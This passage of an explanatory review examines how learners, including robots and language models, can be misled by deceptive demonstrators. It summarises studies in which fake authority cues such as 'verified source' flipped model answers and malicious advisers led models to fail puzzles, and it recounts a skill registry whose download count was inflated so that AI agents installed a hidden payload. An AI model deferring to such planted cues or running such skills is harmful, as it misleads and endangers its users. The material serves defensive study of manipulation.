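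A small change to the kitchen example shows how many independent judges are needed for a recovery. Suppose the counts show ten fake copies of the saboteur and nine real copies of honest people. A fixed share of later learners judge independently, ignoring the counts and copying an honest person, while the rest copy in proportion to the counts. When the total reaches 1,900 copies, the saboteur's share will have fallen from 53% to about 21% if one in five learners judges independently, and to about 5% if half do. If none do, it stays at 53% on average.

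Salganik and Watts falsified the download counts only once, whereas a real saboteur could keep adding to them. Musical taste also differs from skill in that downloading a dull song harms nobody. Still, the experiment shows that quality can partly overcome a false ranking, provided learners can examine what they are choosing.

### Language models and claimed authority

For a language model, prestige is often only a few words in its input. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested 11 models on multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. Each question came with one line saying, without reasons, that a certain kind of person thought a certain answer was right. The researchers varied the person's expertise.

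One of these models, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters, answered 54% of the questions in one medical test correctly without any endorsement. Accuracy fell by 2 percentage points when a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer. It fell by 36 points when a board-certified physician did, and the model also became more confident. A physician's endorsement of the right answer raised accuracy by 38 points. Deferring to physicians would therefore help this model as long as they were right more than about 48% of the time, which honest physicians surely are. But a saboteur could get the same deference by falsely claiming to be a board-certified physician.

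In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026), three other small models also deferred in proportion to claimed medical rank, without being told to.

Larger models can be just as deferential. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, gave eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20, trivia questions with a note that a "verified source" supported a wrong answer. In every model except Gemini-3.1-Pro, the note overturned 45% to 88% of the answers that had been right without it. In the five open-weight models, the same wrong answer had the least effect when the wording was hedged and the most when the note cited a "verified source".

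Most of the models deferred less often to a user who claimed to be an expert than to a note that cited a verified source. Developers have been training models not to agree with users too readily, but Kumar and Chopra found that deference to sources is partly a separate problem. In three models, they found a pattern of internal activity linked to source endorsements. Removing it reduced agreement with wrong sources by roughly 65 to 80 percentage points but had much less effect on agreement with wrong users. A similar intervention reduced agreement with wrong sources in four of the five open-weight models, with no detectable loss of accuracy on two standard tests.

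That may not work in general. In the smaller models that Joswin and colleagues studied, subtracting an average pattern did not reliably restore the right answer, and letting the model reason step by step helped only partly. A model that ignores all claims of authority could also lose the benefit of true ones. *Belief in Authority* (2026) objects that most studies of this kind insert an artificial cue into a single exchange. An assistant that met the same false claim during a long task might check it, or might repeat it until it looked like common knowledge.

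There is less research on how models respond to popularity. Mammen and colleagues mention work by Koo and colleagues (2024) on "bandwagon bias", in which models agree with an answer after reading that, for example, 85% of people believe it. A manipulative demonstrator can make up such a figure as easily as a title.

### A fake bestseller for AI agents

Popularity has already led people to install untrustworthy software for AI agents. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on its user's computer. Users can extend it with "skills", packages of instructions and code from a public registry. In January 2026, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly uploaded a skill with a hidden but harmless payload. He exploited a weakness in the registry's download counter to inflate the skill's count to more than 4,000, which made it the most popular one there. Developers in seven countries ran it. The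 payload only reported back to O'Reilly, but the same access would have let an attacker steal files and passwords.

The counter misled the people who chose the skill, and their agents then followed the skill's instructions. An agent that picks its own skills by download count would remove the one step where a person might have become suspicious. It could also help make a false count true, as happened with most of the songs, because each installation by a misled agent is a real download.

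### What makes a cue costly to fake

Jiménez and Mesoudi consider second-order cues much harder to fake than first-order ones such as confidence. This is plausible in a village, where a fraud who wants a crowd of admirers has to persuade real people to give up their time. On the registry, however, the second-order cue was easier to fake, because writing a convincing skill takes some work and adding thousands of false downloads to the counter took almost none.

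A cue deters fraud when faking it costs more than the saboteur would gain, while honest people can still afford it. Attention meets both conditions when each admirer pays a little. Suppose an endorsement costs £1 and the saboteur would gain £1,000 from being the most popular demonstrator. An honest demonstrator's 4,000 admirers pay £1 each, but a saboteur who invents 4,000 admirers has to pay all £4,000 himself. Free endorsements would not deter him, because he could invent admirers without paying anything.

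Some first-order cues are also hard to fake. Jiménez and Mesoudi give generosity as an example, because people can only give away what they have, though inherited wealth can let an incompetent person be generous. A title is harder to fake if the learner can check it with whoever awarded it. The words "verified source" in a prompt offer no protection, since anyone who can write to the prompt can write them. The label would be more reliable if separate software added it after checking a digital signature and the model could distinguish it from the same words in ordinary text.

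Charging for endorsements keeps out impostors but does not improve the crowd's judgement. If a thousand real people each pay £1 to endorse a demonstrator because it already has the most endorsements, they add almost no information about how good it is. A registry could therefore hide the count until users have tried a skill and rated it. The ratings would come from people who had seen how the skill performed, so a newcomer would have a reason to trust the total.

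## Can a learner rely on a demonstrator's past accuracy?

A learner that sees how things turn out can track each demonstrator's accuracy itself, instead of relying on whom others admire. Under track-record weighting, a demonstrator's influence rises and falls with their past accuracy. This works well against incompetent demonstrators, who lose influence as their mistakes add up, but less well against saboteurs, who can choose when to be right.

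### How an ignored adviser takes over

In *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence*, Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues (2021) analysed a game in which two advisers compete for one client. In each round the client bets on black or white, following one adviser but hearing both. The advisers, who care only about being chosen, see the same evidence about the probability p that black will win, and each reports a probability to the client.

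Once the winning colour is known, the client updates the weight w_i of each adviser:

new w_i = w_i c_i² / (w_1 c_1² + w_2 c_2²)

Here c_i is the probability that adviser i gave to the colour that won. An adviser who reported 0.7 for black has c_i = 0.7 if black wins and 0.3 if white wins. The client follows the adviser with the larger weight. Kurvers and colleagues based this rule on earlier studies of how people choose advisers.

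Suppose the favoured adviser has a weight of 0.8 and reports 4/9 for black. The ignored adviser has a weight of 0.2 and reports 1, claiming that black is certain. If black wins, the ignored adviser's new weight is

0.2 × 1² / (0.8 × (4/9)² + 0.2 × 1²) = 0.2 / 0.358 ≈ 0.56

After one lucky guess, the client follows the adviser it had ignored. If white wins instead, that adviser's weight falls to zero, but the client was not following that adviser anyway. An honest report of 4/9 would have left both weights unchanged.

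With these starting weights, the ignored adviser takes over only if it gave the winning colour more than twice the probability that the favoured adviser did. The favoured adviser can therefore protect its position by reporting moderate probabilities. If it gives black 4/9 and white 5/9, the ignored adviser would need to have given white more than 10/9 to take over after a white win, which is impossible, so the favoured adviser can lose its position only if black wins.

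Kurvers and colleagues looked for an equilibrium, in which neither adviser can gain by changing strategy alone. In the last round, the favoured adviser switches at random between 4/9 and 5/9, the most cautious reports available, and the ignored adviser switches between 0 and 1. If p = 0.4, then 60% of the time the ignored adviser claims that black is certain, even though white is more likely. This adviser wins the client with probability p(1 − p), or 24%. The round before has a similar solution, so an adviser does best to be moderate when followed and to contradict boldly when ignored.

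### Seven tests on people

The researchers tested a milder version of this strategy in a pilot study with 28 people and six preregistered experiments with 802. For 20 rounds, participants chose between two cartoon advisers run by a computer. Both advisers saw 75 of 100 black and white balls, and the computer then drew one of the 100. The honest adviser recommended the more common colour, with confidence that matched the evidence. The strategic adviser did the same when chosen, but when it was ignored and the evidence was weak, it recommended the less common colour with medium confidence.

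The table shows the results for the weakest evidence, where most rounds were close to a coin toss. The coefficient is the change per round in the log-odds of choosing the strategic adviser, starting from even odds. The last column gives the approximate probability of choosing that adviser in round 20.

| Who chose the adviser | Coefficient (95% credible interval) | Chose the strategic adviser in round 20 |
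|---|---|---|
| Individuals, pilot | 0.04 (0.01 to 0.08) | 68% |
| Individuals, paid for wins | 0.10 (0.07 to 0.14) | 87% |
| Individuals, flat payment | 0.04 (0.01 to 0.07) | 68% |
| Individuals, paid for wins, repeat | 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.04) | 55% |
| Individuals, laboratory | 0.09 (0.06 to 0.11) | 85% |
| Groups voting, laboratory | 0.06 (0.03 to 0.09) | 76% |
| Individuals, online | 0.10 (0.08 to 0.13) | 87% |
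| Groups voting, online | 0.10 (0.07 to 0.14) | 87% |
| Pairs who discussed the choice | 0.05 (0.03 to 0.07) | 72% |

Neither voting nor discussion prevented the strategic adviser from gaining influence. The size of the effect is uncertain because the only test without a clear effect repeated the conditions of an earlier test that found one of the largest effects. The effect was generally smaller when the evidence was stronger.

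When the evidence was weakest, people were most likely to switch advisers after a loss in which the ignored adviser had recommended the other colour. Both advisers had the same evidence, so people were mostly reacting to luck. Switching would have been reasonable if one adviser had known more than the other.

The strategic adviser was no more accurate than the honest one, but clients did not lose by choosing the strategic adviser, who from then on gave the same advice the honest adviser would have given. The experiments therefore show that an adviser can gain influence without being more accurate, but they do not show that clients ended up with worse advice. A saboteur would go on to use that influence, which no adviser did in these experiments. Kurvers and colleagues also note that in earlier studies, people playing the adviser tended to exaggerate when ignored instead of contradicting the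 evidence outright.

### Estimating expertise without an answer key

A learner often has no outcomes to check people's answers against, but it can estimate everyone's accuracy from the answers alone, using a method Dawid and Skene published in 1979. The learner starts with a guess at the right answers, such as the majority's, and estimates how reliable each person is if that guess is correct. It then re-estimates the answers, giving reliable people more weight, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

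Suppose a rater who is right 90% of the time prefers answer A, and two raters who are each right 70% of the time prefer answer B. If they err independently and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the odds favoring A over B are 0.9/0.1 to (0.7/0.3)², or about 9 to 5.4. A therefore has a 62% chance of being the better answer, even though most raters chose B.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied this method to the training of language models. For each possible true preference ("A", "B" or "tie"), they estimate how often each rater gives each answer. Comparisons on which reliable raters agree then count for more in training, although even an evenly split comparison keeps half the maximum weight. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a simpler approach that gives each rater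 a single reliability score. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Anthropic researchers in 2022 did not filter raters by agreement, although they banned a few who supplied very poor data.

In principle, Dawid and Skene's method can learn even from a consistent liar. A rater who always picks the worse of two answers is as informative as one who always picks the better, provided the learner knows which rater is which. The learner cannot work this out from the ratings alone. If it swaps "better" and "worse" throughout, the liar becomes a perfect expert, every rater who was right 70% of the time becomes one who is right 30% of the time, and the model fits the data equally well. Starting from the majority's answers usually leads to the correct version when honest raters dominate, but otherwise the learner needs some answers that it knows to be true. A saboteur who lies only on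 the few questions he cares about will look reliable because he answers the rest honestly.

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, brought the idea to demonstrations of behaviour. Their method, ILEED, estimates each person's expertise separately for each kind of situation, so a robot could learn about plates from one person and about glasses from another. It assumes that a demonstrator chooses an action with probability

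P(action) = ρ × P_expert(action) + (1 − ρ) / number of actions

where ρ is expertise, between 0 and 1. With four possible actions, of which an expert would always choose the same one, a demonstrator with ρ = 0.8 chooses it 85% of the time. ILEED beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, which included robot control and chess endgames, and improved the final score by 7% on average.

At ρ = 0, a demonstrator acts at random and still chooses the right action 25% of the time. No value of ρ describes someone who avoids the right action on purpose, so ILEED models every bad demonstrator as incompetent.

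A newer method by Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, allows for consistent bad behaviour. It treats each person's demonstrations as a mixture of good and bad behaviour in unknown proportions. A network is trained to predict who produced each action, and because the proportions differ between people, its predictions help to separate the two kinds of behaviour. In simulated control tasks, the method did about as well as methods trained only on good demonstrations, even when just 5% to 15% of each person's behaviour was good. It still needs at least one answer from an expert to identify the good behaviour. It also assumes that everyone's bad behaviour comes from the same source, which would not be true of a saboteur with his own plan.

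### What a regret bound promises

When outcomes are available, a learner can update its weights after every round and obtain a mathematical guarantee. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single demonstrator, chosen with hindsight. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, gave a method in which the learner follows demonstrator i with probability π_i, then updates it:

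new π_i = π_i × (1 − η(ℓ_i − ℓ_avg))

Here ℓ_i is the demonstrator's loss in that round, between 0 and 1, and ℓ_avg is the average loss weighted by the current probabilities. The step size η sets how fast influence changes. With a suitable η, the expected regret after T rounds with K demonstrators is at most

2√(T ln K)

For ten demonstrators, the bound on regret is about 96 after 1,000 rounds and 3,035 after a million, so the bound per round falls from about 0.1 to 0.003. If one of the ten errs 2% of the time, the learner will err at most about 2.3% of the time over a million rounds, even if the other nine lie in any pattern they like. This guarantee is much stronger than that of majority copying because it requires only one good demonstrator.

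The guarantee covers only the total loss, which can be low even if it includes a disaster. It also requires the loss in any round to be at most 1. Suppose the robot handles 999 mugs and one antique glass worth 1,000 mugs. The designer has to divide every loss by 1,000 to meet this requirement, which makes the bound 1,000 times larger when converted back into mugs. The bound on the robot's regret is then about 96,000 mugs, far more than the 1,999 mugs that everything it handles is worth.

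### Earning trust on mugs and spending it on a glass

A saboteur can exploit this gap by being helpful until something valuable comes along. Suppose the robot halves a demonstrator's weight after each mistake. An honest person makes ten mistakes with the first hundred mugs, and the saboteur makes none. His weight is now 1,024 (2¹⁰) times hers, so when the antique glass arrives, the robot follows him with 99.9% probability. He misleads it and the glass breaks. His weight halves, but the robot will still follow him next time with 99.8% probability. If she made no more mistakes, their weights would be equal only after he had misled the robot ten times.

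*An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021) tested how people use accurate messages to gain trust before deceiving someone. Over 20 rounds, a sender told a receiver which of two states was true, and the receiver found out after each round whether the message was accurate. The fifth round counted five or ten times as much as the others. Some senders were machines that always told the truth, while the human senders earned more when the receiver was wrong. About a quarter of the human senders told the truth for four rounds and lied in the fifth. This earned them more than any other strategy the human senders used, because most receivers who had not yet caught a lie were not cautious in the fifth round.

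A simple mistake in reasoning can explain this. Suppose 20% of senders are machines and a receiver assumes that the humans lie at random half the time. After four true messages, the receiver's probability of facing a machine is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × (1/2)⁴) = 0.8

and so the estimated risk of a lie in the fifth round is only 10%. But if a quarter of the humans are saving their lie for that round, they make up 20% of all senders, so the true risk is at least 20%. Ettinger and Jehiel found that a model in which three-quarters of people reason in this coarse way fits the results better than one in which everyone is fully rational.

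A saboteur can also regain a learner's trust and deceive it again. *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) models a learner with one honest expert and one malicious expert who knows every outcome in advance. The learner cuts the weight it gives an expert by a fixed proportion after each mistake. The malicious expert does more damage by lying when his weight is high and telling the truth when it is low, so that he regains trust whenever the honest expert makes a mistake. If he lied every time, the learner would soon ignore him and do as well as the honest expert. When the honest expert is right 90% of the time and each mistake halves an expert's weight, a simple version of this strategy raises the learner's average loss from 10% to 11.5%. No strategy can raise it above 19% in the long run.

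Bayraktar and colleagues proved that the learner can remove this long-run advantage by making its adjustments smaller over time. The learner's expected loss is then at most about 1,118 over 10,000 rounds, compared with the honest expert's 1,000. Over 100 rounds, though, the limit is 22, compared with the honest expert's 10. Smaller adjustments also weaken the learner's response to a late betrayal. By round 10,000, a lie lowers the malicious expert's weight relative to the honest expert's by only about 2%.

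### Removing the reward for bold lies

Forecasters use proper scoring rules to encourage honesty. Under a proper rule, people expect the best score when they report what they believe. With squared error, for example, an adviser who thinks black has a 40% chance expects a loss of 0.24 from saying so and 0.6 from claiming that black is certain.

A proper scoring rule does not ensure honest reports when advisers care about beating one another. Freeman and colleagues give an example in which one expert thinks an event has a 50% chance and all the others report 0%. Under the usual multiplicative updates, the expert can expect more influence from reporting slightly above 50% than from reporting 50%. If the event happens, the others lose weight, so a good score increases the expert's share of influence more than it would if everyone did well.

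Freeman and colleagues' update removes this incentive because an adviser's weight changes in direct proportion to its loss. In the takeover example, with squared error and η = 0.5, the ignored adviser's bold claim would raise its weight from 0.2 to only 0.22 if black won and lower it to 0.14 if white won. Since black has a 40% chance of winning, the adviser's expected weight after the bold claim is 0.17, compared with about 0.20 after an honest report. The learner must also choose advisers with probability proportional to their weights. If it always followed the adviser with the highest weight, one just behind could still gain by gambling.

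This result covers experts who care only about their influence in the next round. Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, extended it to experts who look further ahead. In their method, the learner picks one expert at random for each past round and gives that expert a penalty point with a probability that rises with the expert's loss. It then follows the expert with the fewest points. The guarantee is looser, with regret over T rounds growing roughly as √(TN) for N experts instead of √(T ln N).

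These methods would discourage Kurvers and colleagues' strategic adviser, who only wants to be chosen, but not a saboteur who wants the antique glass broken, because he won't need the robot's trust afterward.

### Separate scores and limits on harm

A separate score for each kind of object would stop the saboteur from using trust earned on mugs to mislead the robot about glasses, but scores for rare objects would build up slowly. If errors are random, a designer needs about 300 wine-glass demonstrations without a mistake to be 95% confident that a person errs less than 1% of the time. A saboteur who demonstrates correctly until the antique glass appears would have the same clean record. If each result were weighted by the value at risk, he would need a thousand correct mug demonstrations to earn as much credit as one with the antique glass, but he could still build up enough credit to mislead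 the robot.

*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) addresses this more directly by limiting the harm a rater can do on websites that recommend products from users' ratings. The system measures how much each rating changed a prediction and whether the change made the prediction better or worse. It then limits each rater's influence so that the harm the next rating could do never exceeds the net good the rater has done so far, plus a small allowance. A rater who only confirms what the system already predicted earns no credit, so raters cannot build trust on easy cases.

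In the kitchen, the designer could measure credit by the value of what a demonstrator has saved. If the saboteur's advice has saved 50 mugs and bad advice about the antique could cause a loss worth 1,000 mugs, the robot would give his advice on how to hold it at most about 5% weight. On average, he could then destroy little more value than he had saved. A 5% risk might still be too high for an irreplaceable object, so the designer would need a stricter limit there.

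Resnick and Sami's guarantee does not depend on how many raters are honest, but it covers only the immediate effect of each rating, so a rater could still do harm by distorting later predictions. The system also has to learn the truth eventually, which in their setting happens when the user rates the product.

Limits on harm also waste some good advice, because a genuine newcomer has no more reputation than a fake one. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* presents a related protocol for users who decide repeatedly whether to deal with one another. The protocol limits the damage from each malicious user, and an honest user's worst-case loss grows more slowly than the number of interactions. Resnick and Sami proved that some loss of information is unavoidable. The more fake identities a system must withstand, the more information it has to discard from each genuine rater, and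 a system that could withstand an unlimited number would have to ignore everyone.

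## Does it help to ask why a demonstrator acts or speaks?

A robot can't identify a saboteur from his track record if he has been honest so far, but it might do so by considering his motive. If the robot learns that he earns a commission on replacement glasses, it has reason to doubt his advice about the antique glass even if he hasn't lied yet.

Psychologists call this kind of caution epistemic vigilance. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) use the term for the mental abilities that protect people from being misinformed by others. They argue that a reliable informant must be both competent and benevolent, so a listener has to judge both. An accuracy score does not distinguish a clumsy person, who lacks competence, from the saboteur, who knows exactly how to hold a wine glass but lacks benevolence.

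Vigilance is compatible with trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people trust strangers not to bump into them but watch for the occasional careless or aggressive one. They also think vigilance helps keep communication honest, because lying benefits the speaker less often when listeners are alert to it.

The answers to both questions depend on the topic and the situation. A dealer may be a good guide to Japanese prints except when she is selling one. Keeping track of such details takes effort, so people often rely on general impressions. In one experiment that Sperber and colleagues describe, people who saw a face for a tenth of a second judged its trustworthiness much as people with unlimited time did. Such impressions give little protection from a skilled liar. Even trained observers find it hard to detect lies from a person's manner, including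 lies told by three-year-olds. It is often easier to find out what a person stands to gain.

### Advice and spied answers

One way to separate knowledge from motive is to compare what people say with what they do when they are not trying to influence anyone. Watson and Morgan (2024), in *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, did this with an online game for two players. Each player looked at pictures of blue and yellow circles for two seconds and estimated the difference between the number of blue and yellow circles. The first player had easier pictures with the same answers. The second player made a guess, saw either the first player's advice or the first player's own answer (which the researchers called spying), and could then revise the guess.

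The researchers also varied the rewards. In the cooperative version, both players earned a reward if either was right. In the competitive version, only the player with more correct answers earned one. The researchers also ran a neutral version. First players could give false advice, so this experiment tested deceptive demonstrators directly.

As Watson and Morgan expected, players gave the least honest advice when they competed, and information from the other player influenced them least then. Competition is a good reason to distrust a rival's advice, but the rival still wants to answer correctly, so a learner that also ignores the answers it spies loses useful information.

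When second players could choose what to see, most chose to spy. Spied answers were more influential than advice when players had no choice of information, but unexpectedly, advice was more influential when they did, whatever the rewards. This is probably because the minority who asked for advice were already inclined to follow it. They followed it closely even when it came from a competitor. The result suggests that people who seek out advice may be the easiest to mislead, and it is no evidence that advice becomes safer when a learner asks for it.

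### What competitors hold back

Competitors can also harm a learner by withholding what they know. Derex, Godelle and Raymond (2014), in *How does competition affect the transmission of information?*, studied this with 120 people who built virtual fishing nets in groups of five. A net's score depended on its design and on the order in which the player placed the ropes and knots, and nobody could work out that order from the finished net. After each of 15 rounds, players could sell one another finished nets ("products") or step-by-step instructions for building them ("processes").

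In eight groups, the players competed with one another for prizes of 20, 15, 10, 5 and 0 euros. Another sixteen groups competed in pairs, and every member of the winning group received 15 euros. Players in these sixteen groups had no financial reason to withhold anything from their own group.

| | Players competed within their group | Groups competed with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Products sold per group | 6.1 | 10.3 |
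| Processes sold per group | 5.0 | 13.1 |
| Price of a product, as a share of its expected score | 69% | 32% |
| Price of a process, as a share of its expected score | 53% | 47% |

Players who competed within their group traded less and charged more. They also sold slightly more products than processes, while players with a shared interest sold more processes. A buyer could use a finished net but not make another, so selling nets let a player profit without giving away the method. The best players sold more than the others only when their group shared an interest.

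Despite this secrecy, players who competed scored at least as well as those with a shared interest, and both groups outscored people who had worked alone in an earlier experiment. Derex and colleagues suggest that sharing more information may have led whole groups to settle on the same mediocre design, or that people with a shared prize had less reason to invent.

The game displayed each item's true score, so sellers could hide information but could not lie about quality. It did not test saboteurs, so applying its results to them is an inference. In the kitchen, a worker who competes with the robot for a bonus might let it see a polished glass but never the polishing. A robot trained on records of finished work would then lack what it most needs, which is how to do the polishing, even though every record was true.

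### Working backwards from a recommendation

A learner that knows what a speaker wants still has to decide how far to discount the speaker's words. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2025), in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, worked out how an ideal listener would do it. Their model assumes that the speaker gives some weight to the listener's reward and some to their own:

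speaker's combined reward = λ × R_L + (1 − λ) × R_S

Here R_L is what the listener gains from following the advice, R_S is what the speaker gains, and λ measures the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). The speaker assumes the listener will take the advice literally, and tends to choose the advice with the highest combined reward. The listener then uses Bayes' rule to judge the advice, comparing how likely the speaker would have been to give it if it were good with how likely if it were bad.

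Suppose a salesperson recommends one of two rubber pads for the robot's gripper, A or B. Either is equally likely to be the better one. The better pad is worth 1 to the kitchen and the other is worth 0. The salesperson earns a commission, also worth 1, on pad A and nothing on pad B. The chance of recommending A is

P(recommend A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−4d))

where d is how much more the salesperson values a sale of A than a sale of B. The number 4 sets how consistently the salesperson chooses the more rewarding option.

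If A is better, a salesperson with λ = 0.5 gets a combined reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 from selling A and nothing from selling B. The difference is 1, so the salesperson recommends A 98% of the time. If B is better, selling either product brings 0.5, so the salesperson recommends A half the time. Someone who hears "buy A" should therefore think A is better with probability 0.98/(0.98 + 0.50), or 66%. Without the commission, that probability would be 88%.

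The table shows the probability that A is the better pad given that a salesperson recommends it, for salespeople with different levels of benevolence. In the last column, the salesperson receives the commission on A only if A turns out to be better.

| Benevolence (λ) | No commission | Commission on every sale of A | Commission only if A is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 97% | 96% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 66% | 89% |
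| 0.2 | 69% | 52% | 76% |

The ordinary commission makes a selfish person's recommendation almost useless as evidence, because they have a reason to recommend A whether or not it is any good. It hardly affects the credibility of a benevolent person's recommendation. A commission that depends on the buyer's success makes a selfish salesperson's recommendation more credible than it would be with no commission. A rule such as "distrust anyone who is paid" would miss these differences.

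The model can represent a saboteur, although he does not fit neatly on a scale from selfish to altruistic, as a selfish speaker who gains 1 when the kitchen buys the worse pad. If the listener knows this, a recommendation of A means that A has only a 2% chance of being better, so the listener should buy B. This works only while the saboteur expects people to take him literally. Once he expects the listener to do the opposite, he can recommend the better pad and the listener will buy the worse one. If each side keeps anticipating the other, his advice eventually carries no information.

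The listener also needs to know who the saboteur is. If he hides among nine fully altruistic people, the listener should expect a recommendation from any of the ten to be right with probability 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.02, or about 88%. The listener will then follow him as readily as the rest.

### Do people reason this way?

Oktar and colleagues compared the model with the judgements of 626 adults in the United States. Each person imagined receiving advice about a credit card, a house or a medical prescription. The credit-card version varied the adviser (a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner) and the adviser's referral bonus ($0, $10, $100 or $1,000). For each of the 16 combinations, participants rated how far they agreed that the card was a much better choice than others. They also rated how much each adviser cared about them and how attractive each bonus was, and these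 ratings set the model's values for λ and R_S.

People trusted advisers less as the bonus grew, and this effect was weaker for advisers who cared about them. The average ratings for the 16 combinations correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 to 0.99, depending on the scenario. These correlations are weaker support for the model than they appear, because a much simpler rule did about as well. That rule, the speaker's benevolence minus the speaker's incentive, explained 31.9% of the variation in individual answers, compared with 31.7% for the full model.

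A second experiment, with 555 people, could distinguish the full model from the subtraction rule because the speaker and listener shared the reward. In the credit-card scenario, for example, they split the referral bonus equally. The full model predicts that a larger shared bonus increases trust, while the subtraction rule still predicts a decrease. People's trust increased, and it correlated with the full model's predictions at 0.96 in all three scenarios. Its correlations with the subtraction rule's predictions were negative, between −0.21 and −0.59.

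People can therefore take account of how incentives work as well as how large they are. The researchers made this easy, though, by openly stating every incentive, including the bonus that a real saboteur would hide. They also explained the shared rewards beforehand and excluded 83 people who had not understood them. All the advice was imaginary, so nobody lost money by trusting the wrong person.

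### Listening for what a speaker leaves out

The same backward reasoning can help with selective demonstrators, who mislead by leaving things out, so checking their statements for lies won't expose them. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an investigator funded by a drug company who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. The paper presents a Bayesian model in which a vigilant listener considers what else the speaker could have said.

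Suppose the saboteur tests a firm grip on ten thin glasses, and three survive. He can truthfully say "some survived" or "most broke", and he chooses the first. A listener who assumes that he wants to inform expects him to say "most broke" if most had broken and "most survived" if most had survived, and so concludes that exactly five survived. If the listener instead knows that he wants to promote the grip, and so would never say "most broke", any number from one to five is possible, with an average of three if all five numbers are equally likely.

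Fang and colleagues found that credulous listeners learn quickly from cooperative speakers, but persuasive speakers easily mislead them. Vigilant listeners take longer but recover the truth more accurately, even from speakers who care only about persuading them. A vigilant learner that cannot tell which speakers are honest therefore needs more evidence even from those who are. It also has to know which way the speaker is biased. If the saboteur pretended to oppose the firm grip, the listener would correct in the wrong direction.

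### How language models judge motives

Language models read a lot of text whose writers want something, such as product reviews and instructions from other AI agents. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran versions of these human experiments on models that newer ones have since replaced.

They first repeated Watson and Morgan's game with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, adding noise to the pictures to make the models less certain. Both models moved their estimates further towards spied answers than towards advice, and further when the players cooperated than when they competed. The models were more sensitive to the rewards than people were. But when the models reasoned step by step before answering, they moved more than 60% of the way towards the other player's number in three of the four combinations of model and information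 type (advice or spied answers). People moved 34% of the way for advice and 37% for spied answers. Overall, the models relied more on the other player when they reasoned first, which is a risk when that player is lying.

Wu and colleagues then used the credit-card, house and prescription scenarios. They asked each model how benevolent each adviser was, how attractive each incentive was and how good the recommended option was, then checked whether the answers were consistent with one another under the rational model. For four large models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3-70B, the average correlations were between 0.79 and 0.91. These models' judgements also correlated with people's at above 0.92. Three small models did much worse, at 0.29 to 0.61.

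Models trained to reason at length were less consistent than the four large ones. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini had correlations of about 0.7 with the rational model, and DeepSeek-R1 had one of 0.33. DeepSeek-R1's result depended heavily on its role. Its correlation was 0.79 when the adviser spoke to the model itself, but −0.14 when the model was helping a user who had received the advice. People often use assistants in the second way, and a developer who tested only the first would have missed the failure.

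The largest drop came with real advertising. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B judged the products, sponsorship deals and channels in sponsored segments from 300 randomly chosen YouTube videos, with the product names removed. The correlations with the rational model fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. They tended to be higher for short segments than for long ones, which suggests that other details interfered with the models' judgments.

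Reminding the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlation in all 12 combinations of model and prompt, and the increase was significant in eight. Even with the reminder, the highest correlation was only 0.31. These correlations measure how consistent a model's judgements are with one another, not how often it would buy a bad product. An AI model could also depart from the rational model for a good reason, such as the presenter clearly knowing the subject. Wu and colleagues mention this possibility but did not test it.

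### Following bad advice on a solvable puzzle

A model can answer a questionnaire about motives sensibly and still follow a liar's advice during a task. Robinson, Oktar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Under the Influence* with Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto goal squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. One language model played while another gave advice. The adviser had a correct solution and instructions either to help the player or to make it fail. A malicious adviser could lead the player into an unsolvable position or make it waste its limited moves.

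Five models played ten puzzles. On average, they solved 72% alone, 88% with helpful advice and 37% with malicious advice. In another condition, the researchers warned the models that the adviser might be malicious. They also scored vigilance from −1 to 1. The score rises when a model follows good advice or resists bad advice, and falls when it does the reverse.

| Player | Puzzles solved alone | Vigilance, no warning | Vigilance, with warning |
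|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 98% | −0.42 | −0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28% | −0.07 | −0.06 |

Models that were good at the puzzle did not always resist bad advice. GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast performed almost equally well without advice, but GPT-5 still solved 88% of the puzzles when given malicious advice, while Grok 4 Fast mostly followed the advice and failed. The warning helped Gemini 2.5 Pro greatly but DeepSeek-R1 hardly at all. Even with the warning, Grok 4 Fast did much worse than it did without advice, although it could have solved nearly every puzzle by ignoring the adviser.

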